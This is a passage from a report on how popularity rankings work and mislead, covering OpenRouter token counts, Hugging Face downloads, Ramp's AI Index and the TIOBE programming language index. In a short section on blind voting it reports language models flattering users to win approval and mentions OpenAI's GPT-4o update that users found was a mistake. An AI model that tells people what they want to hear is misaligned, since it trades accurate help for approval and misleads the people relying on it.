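| 3 | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 54% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 51% | 33% | 49% |

Most people choose the better option from the third group onwards, but A leads the running total until the seventh. A ranking that counted only the latest month's downloads would therefore show the recovery much sooner than one that counted every download since release.

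Van de Rijt then ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices, in which people chose between pairs of pictures, pieces of music or texts. He gave the less preferred option in each pair a false lead, and the more preferred one eventually won every time.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) manipulated ratings on a social news site. Users corrected the undeserved negative ratings, but an undeserved positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final ratings by 25%.

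Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can easily find the less popular options and that popularity doesn't make an option more valuable. Both assumptions often fail for language models. Many people never look beyond an app's default model, and a widely used model is more valuable because colleagues are more likely to know how to use it.

### Which rankings are at risk

Copying other people's choices is mainly a problem for rankings based on usage or downloads, particularly if people consult the ranking before they choose. A blind vote removes this problem because the voter doesn't know which models wrote the answers or how other people voted.

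Blind voting doesn't prevent flattery, which works just as well when voters don't know which model they are rating. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting, but a model can still tell people what they want to hear in a short, plain answer. Flattery also affects usage rankings, since people return to models that please them. A test with a fixed answer key avoids the effects of both flattery and brand recognition, because wrong answers get no credit regardless of how pleasing or famous the model is.

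Time probably won't correct a preference for flattery either. Both van de Rijt and Salganik and his colleagues define quality as what people choose when they can't see others' choices. If most people would choose the flattering model on their own, that model would end up first in a market that worked as van de Rijt describes.

Still, users often know things that testers don't. The office's staff can see whether a reply to a tenant needed rewriting, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped OpenAI see, within two days of the full release, that the GPT-4o update was a mistake. Approval is probably most reliable when people soon see the results of an answer. A programmer quickly finds out that a program doesn't run, but the manager who sends her angry letter may never learn that a calmer one would have got the rent paid.

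### Popular and neglected models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers a more direct comparison of popularity and quality. It hosts over two million models, and about 30 of them account for 95% of the downloads, according to *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026). The researchers tested more than 2,000 models from four families. Each family consists of an official model and versions that other people have trained further, so all its members cost about the same to run.

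Every model family tested had little-used versions that beat the popular ones. The largest gap was in arithmetic word problems, where the best version of Mistral 7B scored 80.7% and the official one 40.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 96.0% and 83.2%. Some of these versions may have been trained on questions very similar to those in the test, so the gaps could overstate the difference on new problems.

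Users had little chance of finding these models, since over 90% of them had no published results for the tasks they were good at. Presentation seems to affect the popularity of other models too. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on the site, found that popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to research papers. This doesn't prove that better descriptions cause downloads, because developers who write careful descriptions may also build their models more carefully.

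The downloads were still far from useless as a guide. The following table gives average scores over a mixture of tests:

| Family | Version picked at random | Best official version | Best version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Most downloads are of official versions. In three of the four families, choosing an official version gave a user at least three-quarters of the possible improvement over a random pick. The real proportion may be higher, because the best of several hundred scores is partly luck, and the 0.8-point gain for Qwen2.5 7B is within the margin of error. The exception is Mistral 7B, whose users would have gained 14 points from a version that hardly anyone downloaded.

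## OpenRouter's ranking by tokens processed

Download counts show how many times people fetched a model, but not how much they used it. OpenRouter, an aggregator that gives customers access to many developers' models through one account, comes closer to measuring use because it ranks models by the number of tokens they process for its customers. In the week to 6 December 2026, the models processed 235 trillion tokens in total, and one cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek processed more than a third of them.

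### How OpenRouter compiles the ranking

Customers buy credit from OpenRouter and name a model in each request. When several companies run the same open-weight model, OpenRouter can choose between them by price and speed. It earns most of its income from fees, which in 2025 came to 5.5% of the credit customers bought, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

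The ranking counts both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the weekly list covers the last seven complete days, and the free and paid versions of a model have separate entries. OpenRouter leaves out requests that customers keep private. In 2025, it gave a 1% discount to customers who let it count their requests.

Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and OpenRouter uses whatever count the company reports. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* therefore warns against comparing tokens from different companies directly. If one model's tokenizer divides a document into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,200, the ranking credits the second model with 20% more use for the same document.

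OpenRouter served more than 5 million developers in December 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as mainly people who build apps and websites, with young companies overrepresented. Larger and older companies are more likely to buy access directly from a model's developer or a cloud service.

The ranking covers only traffic that passes through OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), this excludes developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models run on a company's own computers, and chat apps. The ranking therefore doesn't count the property-management staff who use ChatGPT.

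OpenRouter's ranking leaves out a large amount of traffic. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API handled about 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter has since grown to about 34 trillion a day, but traffic elsewhere has probably grown too. OpenRouter acknowledges on its rankings page that the rankings "measure adoption, not quality", and that a higher token total doesn't by itself mean that people prefer a model.

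### The leaders in December 2026

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 ranked first in the week to 6 December with 85.9 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models combined. *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), an article by China's national radio (央广网), reports that it had led for seven weeks. An earlier version of V4.1 Flash was second, followed by models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Tencent. The highest-ranked American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place with 9.2 trillion tokens after a 40% rise in one week.

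Seven of the top ten models were Chinese, and they processed 57.6% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The other three were American and processed 9%. That is a ratio of 6.4 to 1, but it leaves out the models below tenth place, which processed a third of the tokens. Even if those models were all American, Chinese models would still have led, but only by about 1.4 to 1.

The results differ when requests are counted instead of tokens. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests that week. Four American developers received 46.9% of them and four Chinese developers 43.9%. DeepSeek was again first, with 30.6%, but OpenAI and Google came next, with 21.4% and 17.6%, and Anthropic was only fifth.

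The token and request counts differ because some models receive longer requests than others. The average request had about 29,000 tokens. DeepSeek's two leading models processed 42.2% of the tokens, so its requests averaged at least 40,000, while requests to other companies' models averaged 24,000 or fewer. A year earlier, OpenRouter processed about 1.1 billion requests and 6.2 trillion tokens a week, or about 5,600 tokens per request. Since then, the number of requests has grown about sevenfold and their average length about fivefold, so total tokens have grown nearly fortyfold.

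Spending favours the American developers more clearly. In the last full week of November, writing code to carry out a design made up 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter. Seven of the ten models that earned most from this work came from outside China, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*. In the ranking by tokens, seven of the top ten were Chinese. The best Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 11th, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

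### Requests, tokens or money

The choice of unit can matter a lot. Suppose model A answers short questions for many people, while model B does long programming jobs for fewer people.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | A, by 10 to 1 |
| Tokens per request | 2,000 | 50,000 | |
| Total tokens | 2 billion | 5 billion | B, by 5 to 2 |
| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $0.50 | |
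| Total spending | $20,000 | $2,500 | A, by 8 to 1 |

Token counts are the best guide to computing work, which makes them useful for planning a data centre. Request counts better show how often people or their programs use a model. Spending shows what customers thought was worth paying for, and if a model earns a lot at a high price, some of them presumably decided that a cheaper one wouldn't do.

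Spending is also a flawed measure because it depends on price. If model A halved its price and its usage stayed the same, spending on it would fall to $10,000, even though it had become better value. None of the three units measures how many people use a model. Model A's million requests could come from a million visitors or from one company's customer-service program.

The number of similar businesses that tried a model and kept it would be more useful to the office than any of these. OpenRouter doesn't publish that number, and publishing it without revealing what individual customers use would be hard.

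### How a count can rise without more customers

The simplest way to raise a model's token count is to offer it free. In OpenRouter's list for the week to 6 September 2026, two of the top ten entries were free versions, MiniMax M3 with 5.0 trillion tokens and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 3.6 trillion. Readers can see that these were free and give them less weight. This is harder when a developer tests a new model under a false name, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it offered GPT-4.1 free on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha" before its official release.

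The model Space Bunny Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in late September 2026 and reached third place in less than a week, with nearly 14 trillion tokens. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026) reports speculation that MiniMax had made it, which neither company had confirmed. If it was free, as Optimus Alpha had been, much of that traffic may have come from people who were curious or wanted to save money. Few customers could have tested it carefully in so short a time.

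Automatic routing can also raise a model's token count. Customers can name a fallback model, which gains tokens when their preferred model isn't available. Routing between companies that run the same model doesn't change that model's total. An app's developer may also set a default model for thousands of users who never see its name, so all their tokens count toward a model that one person chose.

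Agents have the largest effect, because they reread the whole conversation at each step. Suppose an agent starts a programming job with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000. Over 20 steps it reads 580,000 tokens, although the conversation contains fewer than 50,000 by then. Four such jobs use nearly as many tokens as the office's email does in a month (2.4 million).

If a less capable model needs 40 steps for the same job, it reads 1.96 million tokens, or 3.4 times as many. A model that makes mistakes and has to correct them can therefore rank above one that gets the job done quickly. Customers would drop it if the mistakes caused them enough trouble, but with a very cheap model they may not notice or care. The extra steps raise spending less than they raise token counts, because rereading is cheap.

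Agents evidently still depend on people to start them, at least in business. Ramp, an American corporate card and invoice payment company, can see how many tokens its customers buy each day. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use was steady through the working week and fell sharply at the weekend, just like their other card spending. If agents were running unsupervised around the clock, use would be more even. Forgotten programs are therefore unlikely to account for most of the tokens. Agents that people start still reread as much as any others.

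### Programming, role-play and a quarter of a percent of prompts

The most detailed study of OpenRouter's traffic is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by three people at OpenRouter and two at the investment firm a16z, one of OpenRouter's investors. *State of AI* analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from about two years, concentrating on the 13 months to November 2025, and describes OpenRouter's data as a "representative lens" on how people use language models. Demirer and colleagues, who used data from the same site, warn against treating its market shares as representative of the world. Their caution seems right, because many of OpenRouter's customers are start-ups and app developers.

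Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read any prompts or answers. They worked from metadata, such as the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens and the customer's billing country. To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran a Google program that sorted about 0.25% of prompts by subject. These prompts came only from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

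With billions of requests, a sample of a quarter of a percent is large enough that random error should be tiny. There are more serious doubts about which requests the sample contains and how the program labels them. Customers who accept a discount for sharing data may be more price-sensitive than the rest, and companies with confidential work are likely to refuse. The program reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or very roughly 250 tokens, which in a long agent job may cover only the standard instructions at the top.

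Programming made up nearly half of the tokens in late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, who used OpenRouter's published categories. Technology and role-play, in which people write stories or chat with invented characters, each made up about 15%. Role-play's share depends partly on how it is defined. Demirer and colleagues include adult content in it, while the online version of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues lists adult content separately. Programming would probably make up a smaller share of requests than of tokens, because programming jobs tend to be long.

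A ranking of this traffic therefore largely shows which models programmers use, though a good deal of the traffic is for fiction. The office could learn more from OpenRouter's lists for separate tasks, which now rank models by share of spending.

### Why most customers don't use the best model

Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter as a market. Their interests differ from OpenRouter's, but they do have some, since two of the four worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, which both sell access to models. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and matched them with scores on the Intelligence Index as it stood in 2025. They also had records of which models each customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, used between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more established companies than OpenRouter's, but they had far fewer models to choose from,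 mostly OpenAI's.

Open-weight models were much cheaper than closed ones with the same score. The study estimated the difference from the prices of 152 models, adjusting for other factors such as a model's age and how much text it could read at once. Being open lowered the natural logarithm of the price by about 2, which is the same as multiplying the price by e⁻², or about 0.135. If a closed model cost $1 per million tokens, a comparable open one would therefore cost about 14 cents. The study rounds this saving of about 87% to 90% elsewhere.

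Yet closed models processed most of the tokens. In the study's introduction, the open models' share is "consistently below 30%", but in a later passage it rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falls back to 25% by December. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) were studying the role of open models at the same time.

Customers may have paid more because the closed models were better in ways that the Intelligence Index didn't measure, or because they distrusted open models over their reputation, privacy or the lack of customer support. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Use was a more accurate guide to quality than the benchmark scores if the closed models were better, but a less accurate one if customers were just wary of unfamiliar names.

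The pattern reversed within months. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week of 2026. 刘 reports that the bank UBS thinks companies used to look mainly at a model's ability and now give more weight to value for money. Token shares alone don't show whether the models, the prices or the customers changed most, so the low share in 2025 didn't prove that open models were inferior.

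The leaders also changed quickly. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point in the year. The turnover continued in 2026. Tencent's Hy4 preview, the leader in early September, processed 14.7 trillion tokens a week, about a sixth of V4.1 Flash 1017's volume three months later.

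No model led in every category. Google's models led in just over half of the 12, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap coding model. The models people used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those used for translation had the lowest, 0.32. For help with search-engine marketing, people paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens read, compared with 16 cents for legal questions. A customer may not discover a legal mistake for years, so the low price people paid doesn't show that cheap models are good enough for legal work.

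By the end of 2025, half of all tokens went to models that scored 0.44 or less, and 90% to models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored more than 0.7. Many customers who chose a weaker model had probably decided that the extra ability of a stronger one wasn't worth the extra money. A ranking by tokens is therefore better evidence of which models are good enough and cheap enough for large amounts of work than of which are most capable.

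Capability does affect use when the price stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with better benchmark scores. The older model immediately lost about as many tokens as the newer one gained. Novelty may explain part of this, but one would expect the same switch if customers noticed an improvement. Some customers kept using 3.7 heavily, because they preferred it for certain jobs or hadn't got round to switching.

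Habit seems to be strong in general. More than half of the companies on Azure used only one model in a given month. Most of the rest still gave over 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were only trying out the others. A company's tokens this month may therefore reflect a comparison it made last year.

When several companies sold the same open-weight model, a company that was 10% cheaper processed about 12% more tokens on the same day. This figure exaggerates how closely customers watch prices, because OpenRouter's software sends many of these requests to the cheapest supplier. Without adjusting for differences between models, the same calculation gives only 6% more tokens for a 10% lower price. That is a poor estimate of the effect of price, because expensive models are often better, and their quality attracts customers despite the price.

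*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, is the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of the study and uses only the OpenRouter data. It repeats the findings on the 90% price gap, the rapid turnover and the lack of a single leader across uses.

### Do higher scores go with more use?

*Smartest isn't most used* (November 2026), an automated analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, compared models' Intelligence Index scores with their token counts on OpenRouter. OpenRouter listed 36 models that had a score, and the analysis covered the 26 that had been among the site's 50 most-used models on at least one day between 3 October and 1 November.

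It found no clear relationship. The Spearman rank correlation between score and use was −0.13, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score but came fifth in use, and GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score but came 20th. The most-used model, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 27.8, below the median of 31.1.

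But GLM 5.3 Flash wasn't OpenRouter's most-used model in that period. The analysis gives it 55.1 trillion tokens over 30 days, or about 13 trillion a week, which is close to the 12.2 trillion that *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports for the week of 5 to 11 October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion that same week. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek's models held first and second place in each of the five weeks to 22 November. V4.1 Flash must be missing from the sample, perhaps because OpenRouter's list had no score for it or used another name.

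The omission is embarrassing for an analysis of popularity, but it probably made little difference to the result. The October version of V4.1 Flash scores 33, close to the middle of the sample, and a very popular model with an average score is evidence neither for nor against a link between popularity and score.

The small number of models is a bigger limitation. With only 26, a correlation of −0.13 is consistent with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.3. The analysis also estimated that a model scoring 20 points higher would have a plausible range of a quarter as many tokens to more than twice as many. Use could rise or fall a lot with the score, and the analysis would have struggled to detect it.

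Some of the scores may also not reflect how customers used the models. Kimi K3's score of 17.4, the lowest in the sample, comes from its "low" setting, in which a model generally reasons less before it answers. Its token count presumably includes customers who used higher settings and got better answers.

The sample also makes a relationship harder to find, because it contains only models that were already popular. Suppose six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and process 1, 2, 12, 9, 10 and 11 trillion tokens. The rank correlation is 0.66, largely because the two models with the lowest scores are also the least used. If an analyst includes only models with at least 5 trillion tokens, those two are dropped, and the correlation among the remaining four is −0.2.

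This happens because a strong model can get onto a list of popular models on ability alone, while a weak one needs some other attraction, such as a very low price. The list leaves out the many weak models that nobody wants, which are the best evidence that capability matters. The Stochastic Parrot acknowledges that its result applies only to models with substantial traffic.

Within that group, the finding is plausible and fits what Demirer and colleagues reported a year earlier. A customer choosing between two popular models can't assume that the one that processes more tokens scores higher. But the analysis gives no reason to think that an obscure model is as good as a popular one, so a business with time to test only a few models could still sensibly start with the popular ones.

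### Counting the companies that pay

Ramp also publishes a monthly AI Index, which counts companies instead of tokens. A company counts as an adopter if it paid for any AI product or service during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covers more than 85,000 businesses in the United States and that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September 2026.

Anthropic led the index published in August, with 43.5% of businesses paying it, followed by OpenAI with 39.7% and xAI with 4.0% (方, 2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*). Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares add up to 83.2%, far more than the share of businesses that paid for any AI. If total adoption was about the same as in September, at least 27% of businesses were paying both.

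The choice of unit also matters in Ramp's data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought and 23% of their spending on tokens. Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens but 11.4% of the spending, so customers paid about twice as much per token for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol. More businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI, but GPT-5.6 Sol processed about four times as many tokens as Fable 5.

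The leaders on Ramp and OpenRouter are clearly different:

| Source | What it counts | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 30 November to 6 December | Tokens, by model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| OpenRouter, same week | Text requests, by developer | DeepSeek, 30.6% | OpenAI, 21.4% |
| Ramp AI Index, published in August | US businesses that pay, by developer | Anthropic, 43.5% | OpenAI, 39.7% |

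Some of the difference comes from their customers. Ramp's are all in the United States, while more than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from other countries. Ramp also records who received the money, and a business that runs a DeepSeek model through a cloud service pays the cloud company, so Ramp's index probably understates the use of open-weight models. It also misses free use.

A company that pays $20 a month counts for as much in the index as one that pays $2 million. This keeps a few huge customers from deciding the order, as they could on OpenRouter, but it also counts a forgotten subscription as adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) interprets the September figure as meaning that more than half of all businesses paid for AI. But Ramp's customers chose a fairly new financial service, so they may well be quicker than most businesses to buy new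 software.

Surveys give higher figures because they measure use rather than payment. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. Benaich points out that more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and that an organisation counts even if only one team uses AI.

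Tokens and payments don't grow at the same rate, either. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending on AI by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October. OpenRouter's weekly total rose by 47%, from 172 trillion tokens in early October to 252 trillion in late November. The two figures cover different customers and dates, but cheap models and long agent jobs can increase token use that much while spending rises far less.

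## The TIOBE index of programming languages

OpenRouter and Ramp can count use only because traffic and payments pass through their systems. The TIOBE index of programming languages needs no private records, because it counts web pages that anyone can find through a search engine. TIOBE Software, a Dutch company that also sells software for checking the quality of code, has monthly data going back to June 2001, when the index covered 25 languages. It now covers more than 150. (The name stands for *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Oscar Wilde's play.)

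### From search results to a percentage

TIOBE began in 2002 by searching only Google for the exact phrase "X programming", with each language's name in place of X, and comparing the numbers of results. It still uses the same phrase but now searches about 25 sites, including Google, Baidu, Wikipedia, Amazon and YouTube. ITPUB's *Is PHP Really the Top Language?*, a summary of the method, explains that a site qualifies only if it reports how many results it found.

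If TIOBE simply added up the hits, the site with the most pages would swamp the rest. It therefore works out each language's share of the hits on each site and averages the shares:

Rating of language i = (h(i,1)/H(1) + h(i,2)/H(2) + … + h(i,n)/H(n)) / n

Here h(i,1) is the number of hits for language i on site 1, H(1) is the total for 50 languages on that site, and n is the number of sites. An invented example with two sites and three languages gives:

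| Language | Hits on site 1 | Share of site 1 | Hits on site 2 | Share of site 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 10% | 35% |
| B | 300,000 | 30% | 6,000 | 60% | 45% |
| C | 100,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 30% | 20% |

Language A has almost twice as many hits in total, but language B ranks first because the small site has the same weight as the large one.

TIOBE doesn't seem to weight all sites equally in practice. ITPUB lists weights of 7.69% for Google, 7.38% for Baidu and 7.08% for Wikipedia, and each later site's weight is about 0.31 percentage points lower than the one before. These weights fit a rule that gives the last of 25 sites one part, the next-to-last two, and so on up to 25 for Google. If the same rule applied to the two sites in the example, site 1 would have two-thirds of the weight, and A would lead B by 43% to 40%.

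The weights have also changed. In 2008, TIOBE gave five search engines equal weight, according to the blog post *Off Topic* (2008). In 2013, Google and the blogging site Blogger had 28% each.

### Ambiguous names and entry rules

TIOBE adds the word "programming" to its searches because language names such as Python and Ruby have other meanings. This doesn't always exclude unrelated results. Besemer (2002), in *TIOBE; defintion of rating index*, objected that "basic programming" probably appeared among his cable television options, unrelated to the language BASIC.

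To correct for such mistakes, TIOBE checks the first 100 pages of results on each search engine for false matches and sets a "confidence factor" for the language, according to its definition, quoted in *TIOBE index* (Gautier, 2010). *Searching 'D' or 'dlang' makes difference to TIOBE index* (biocyberman, 2018) notes that the language D had a factor of 90% in 2018. With that factor, 100,000 hits count as 90,000. TIOBE also excluded pages containing "3-D programming" or the name of an unrelated program, DTrace.

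Some languages have several names or close relatives, which TIOBE groups together, counting only the hits for the name that has the most. TIOBE (2022) admits that this misses some pages, but adding up the hits for every name would count a page twice if it used two of them, and would reward people for inventing obscure names. An exact count would need a search for every combination of names, which means 32,768 searches for a group of 15 names.

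In a blog post, Marco Cantu (2020), who works for the company that makes Delphi, describes a strange result of grouping. TIOBE decided to credit 95% of the hits for Pascal to Delphi, a closely related language, and Pascal fell from 15th place in 2015 to 232nd in 2020. But Cantu points out that TIOBE counts only the hits for the most common name in Delphi's group. The reassigned hits therefore added nothing to Delphi's total unless Pascal had more hits than Delphi.

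To enter the index, a language needs its own Wikipedia article and more than 5,000 Google hits for the usual search phrase. It must also be Turing complete, meaning it can express any calculation a computer can perform, given enough time and memory. This rule excludes HTML, the markup language of web pages. It also excluded SQL, the standard language for querying databases, until someone pointed out to TIOBE in 2018 that SQL is Turing complete. SQL was decades old by then, and its long absence was unrelated to how many people used it. It now ranks eighth.

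### What TIOBE says the index measures

TIOBE states on its website that the index is "not about the best programming language", nor about the language in which people have written the most code. It still suggests using the index to choose a language for a new software system. Popularity is relevant to that choice because a company that picks a popular language will probably find it easier to hire programmers and buy tools.

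The link between hits and programmers is weaker. TIOBE says it bases the ratings on the number of skilled engineers, courses and suppliers worldwide, but the formula uses only hits. A page containing "Java programming" counts the same whether it is an advertisement for a course, a job description or a complaint about Java. Copies of the page on other sites can count too. *Off Topic* gives the example of a popular article that appears on hundreds of blogs.

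A rating is also a share of a total, so a language's rating can fall without the language losing any pages if pages about other languages multiply. Crouse (2025), in *TIOBE Programming Index News August 2025*, reported a rating of 26.14% for Python. By September 2026, Python's rating had dropped below 18%, and two months later it was back up to 20.86%. The use of Python is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

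### Sudden movements

In April 2004, Java and C++ fell sharply in the index. *Programming Language Index (tiobe index)* (Monteiro de Carvalho, 2010) quotes TIOBE's explanation that Google had removed many websites that had artificially raised their position in its search results. Neither the languages nor TIOBE's method had changed. A few months later, TIOBE added two more search engines, MSN and Yahoo, to reduce such jumps.

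It happened again in May 2018, when Google reported half as many hits as the month before. The drop was uneven, so it changed languages' shares of the total. Perl fell from 10th to 18th and assembly language from 8th to 13th, while Scala rose from 31st to 20th, according to Dice's *TIOBE Claims Google Scrambled Its Programming Language Rankings* (2018). TIOBE promised to add "compensation functions" to correct for such changes.

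The wording of the query matters as well. The company behind the language Julia noticed that people often write "the Julia language", perhaps because Julia is also a woman's name, and that TIOBE misses these pages. For JuliaHub's *Thoughts on TIOBE's Language Ranking Methodology* (2019), it took TIOBE's top 40 languages and ranked them again, counting pages that contained either "X programming" or "X language". These are the changes in rank that it reported:

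| Language | TIOBE's ranking | JuliaHub's ranking with "X language" added |
|---|---|---|
| Groovy | 11th | 38th |
| ActionScript | 38th | 14th |
| Julia | 36th | 28th |

JuliaHub had an obvious interest in a method that favoured Julia, but that doesn't explain the much larger changes for the other two. A more serious problem is that JuliaHub compared its new ranking with TIOBE's published one, apparently without first repeating TIOBE's query, so some of the movement may come from searching on different days or making different corrections. The test shows that an outsider's reasonable attempt at the same measurement can give a very different order, but not how much of the difference the two extra words caused.

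The day of the search affects the results. JuliaHub found that Google's counts varied enough over a few weeks to move a language several places. In 2009, Walter Bright, the creator of D, got 437,000 hits for "D programming" and an hour later got 187,000. Wrede (2009) quotes Bright's figures in *Massive loss for D on Tiobe* and reports 184,000 from his own search.

Perl rose from 25th place to 9th in the year to August 2025, although its best years were around 2003 to 2005. TIOBE's chief executive, Paul Jansen, told Crouse that he had rechecked the data and found the increase accurate, but didn't know why it had happened. Perl ended the year in 11th place and was 13th in May 2026.

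Jansen's check presumably confirmed that the search sites had reported those hits, but it couldn't show that more people were using Perl. A company deciding whether to train its staff in Perl would need to know whether the new pages were courses and job advertisements or something else, and a hit count doesn't include that information.

### Adding the magic words

Some programmers have tried to raise their language's rating by editing web pages. In 2008, several Delphi bloggers added the phrase "Delphi programming" to every page of their blogs. In *The Many Faces of Delphi*, McKeeth (2008) encouraged others to join in. He had found 63,800 pages about Delphi on the developer network site of Delphi's maker, but only 1,240 of them contained the phrase.

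Perl's users did the same. *Do your piece to fix TIOBE or stop talking about it* (2013) reported 5,194 results for "perl" on Wikipedia, but only 179 for "perl programming". It argued that Python programmers have to add "programming" to distinguish the language from the snake, while Perl programmers have no reason to. The site that published it put "perl programming" in the footer of every page. One reader updated about 400 of his own pages, but by his account he added "Programming Perl", which reverses the word order in TIOBE's query.

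McKeeth denied that this was gaming the index, since the pages really were about Delphi and he only wanted TIOBE to count them. A critic of the Perl campaign called it just search-engine optimisation, and another foresaw an arms race between languages. The edits correct a real undercount, but they also raise a language relative to those whose users don't make them, even though neither has gained programmers.

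### When a gap is too small to matter

In March 2026, SQL overtook R, a language for statistics, with a rating of 2.00% to R's 1.88%. R had been ahead the month before. Ticong interprets this as a sign of tight competition near the bottom of the top ten, where small changes in the amount of online material can reverse the order.

The gap was 0.12 percentage points, so R could have closed it by increasing its share by about 6%. Search counts can change by more than that without any change in the languages, as the count in Bright's search did within an hour, though averaging over 25 sites should smooth out some of this. C would have needed to increase its share by 84% to catch up with Python that month, and ordinary fluctuations are unlikely to close a gap that large. TIOBE's table, unlike Arena's, shows no margin of error, so readers have to judge for themselves which gaps are real.

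Later rankings tend to contradict comments about small movements. In his review of 2025, Jansen wrote that Go seemed to have lost its place in the top ten permanently. In April 2026, he suggested that the rise of Rust, then 16th, might be levelling off. According to *TIOBE Index June 2026* (Ticong, 2026), Rust reached a record 12th place in June, and Jansen revised his opinion. Rust entered the top ten in July.

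By November, Go was back in tenth place with 1.69%, and Rust had dropped out with 1.63%. TechRepublic's *TIOBE Index for November 2026* (2026) also reports that Python gained 1.63 points that month, as much as Rust's entire rating. (Jansen is at least candid about this, and admits to "a long history of making incorrect predictions".)

### In defence of the index

The top of the ranking is far more stable than these cases suggest. Java, C, C++, C# and Python were the top five in November 2015, according to Dice's *Java Tops TIOBE's Popular-Languages List* (2015). The same five led in May 2022 and November 2026, in the same order on both dates. Stability alone doesn't prove that a measure is right, since a bias can be stable too. But nobody seriously doubts that these five are among the world's most used languages, and a method that produced nonsense would be unlikely to keep them at the top.

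TIOBE also has a continuous 25-year record, which few rankings in computing can match. Readers can use it to see whether a language has been growing or shrinking over a decade. TIOBE makes these comparisons easier by publishing 12-month averages of past positions, which smooth out most unusual monthly results.

The record isn't perfectly consistent, because TIOBE has changed the sites, the weights and the way it removes outliers. In February 2022, it switched from Alexa to Similarweb for the web-traffic data it uses to choose the sites. Python, C and Java each gained more than a percentage point that month, according to Slashdot's *TIOBE Adjusts Programming Language Popularity Calculations. Python, C, and Java Still Popular*.

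The index is also cheap to produce. Covering 150 languages on 25 sites takes about 3,750 basic searches a month, which a program can run. The method needs no voters, expert graders or cooperation from the makers of the languages. A popularity index for language models could save money in the same way.

Finally, TIOBE publishes its method, which is why JuliaHub and Cantu could criticise it in detail, but outsiders still can't check everything. In 2010, someone Gautier was replying to had noticed that TIOBE didn't publish the confidence factor for Ada. The complete set of past ratings costs $5,000. When Cantu searched Google in 2020, he got 5.7 times as many hits for "C programming" as for "Pascal programming", but C's rating was more than 22 times that of Delphi's group, which includes Pascal. The other sites and the confidence factors may explain the difference, but Cantu couldn't check.

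TIOBE is also slow to make the improvements it has listed. In 2019, TIOBE said on its website that partial support for searches in other languages, starting with Baidu, would be complete within a few months. The same promise was there in 2022, and TIOBE (2024) repeated it.

### How PYPL and RedMonk count

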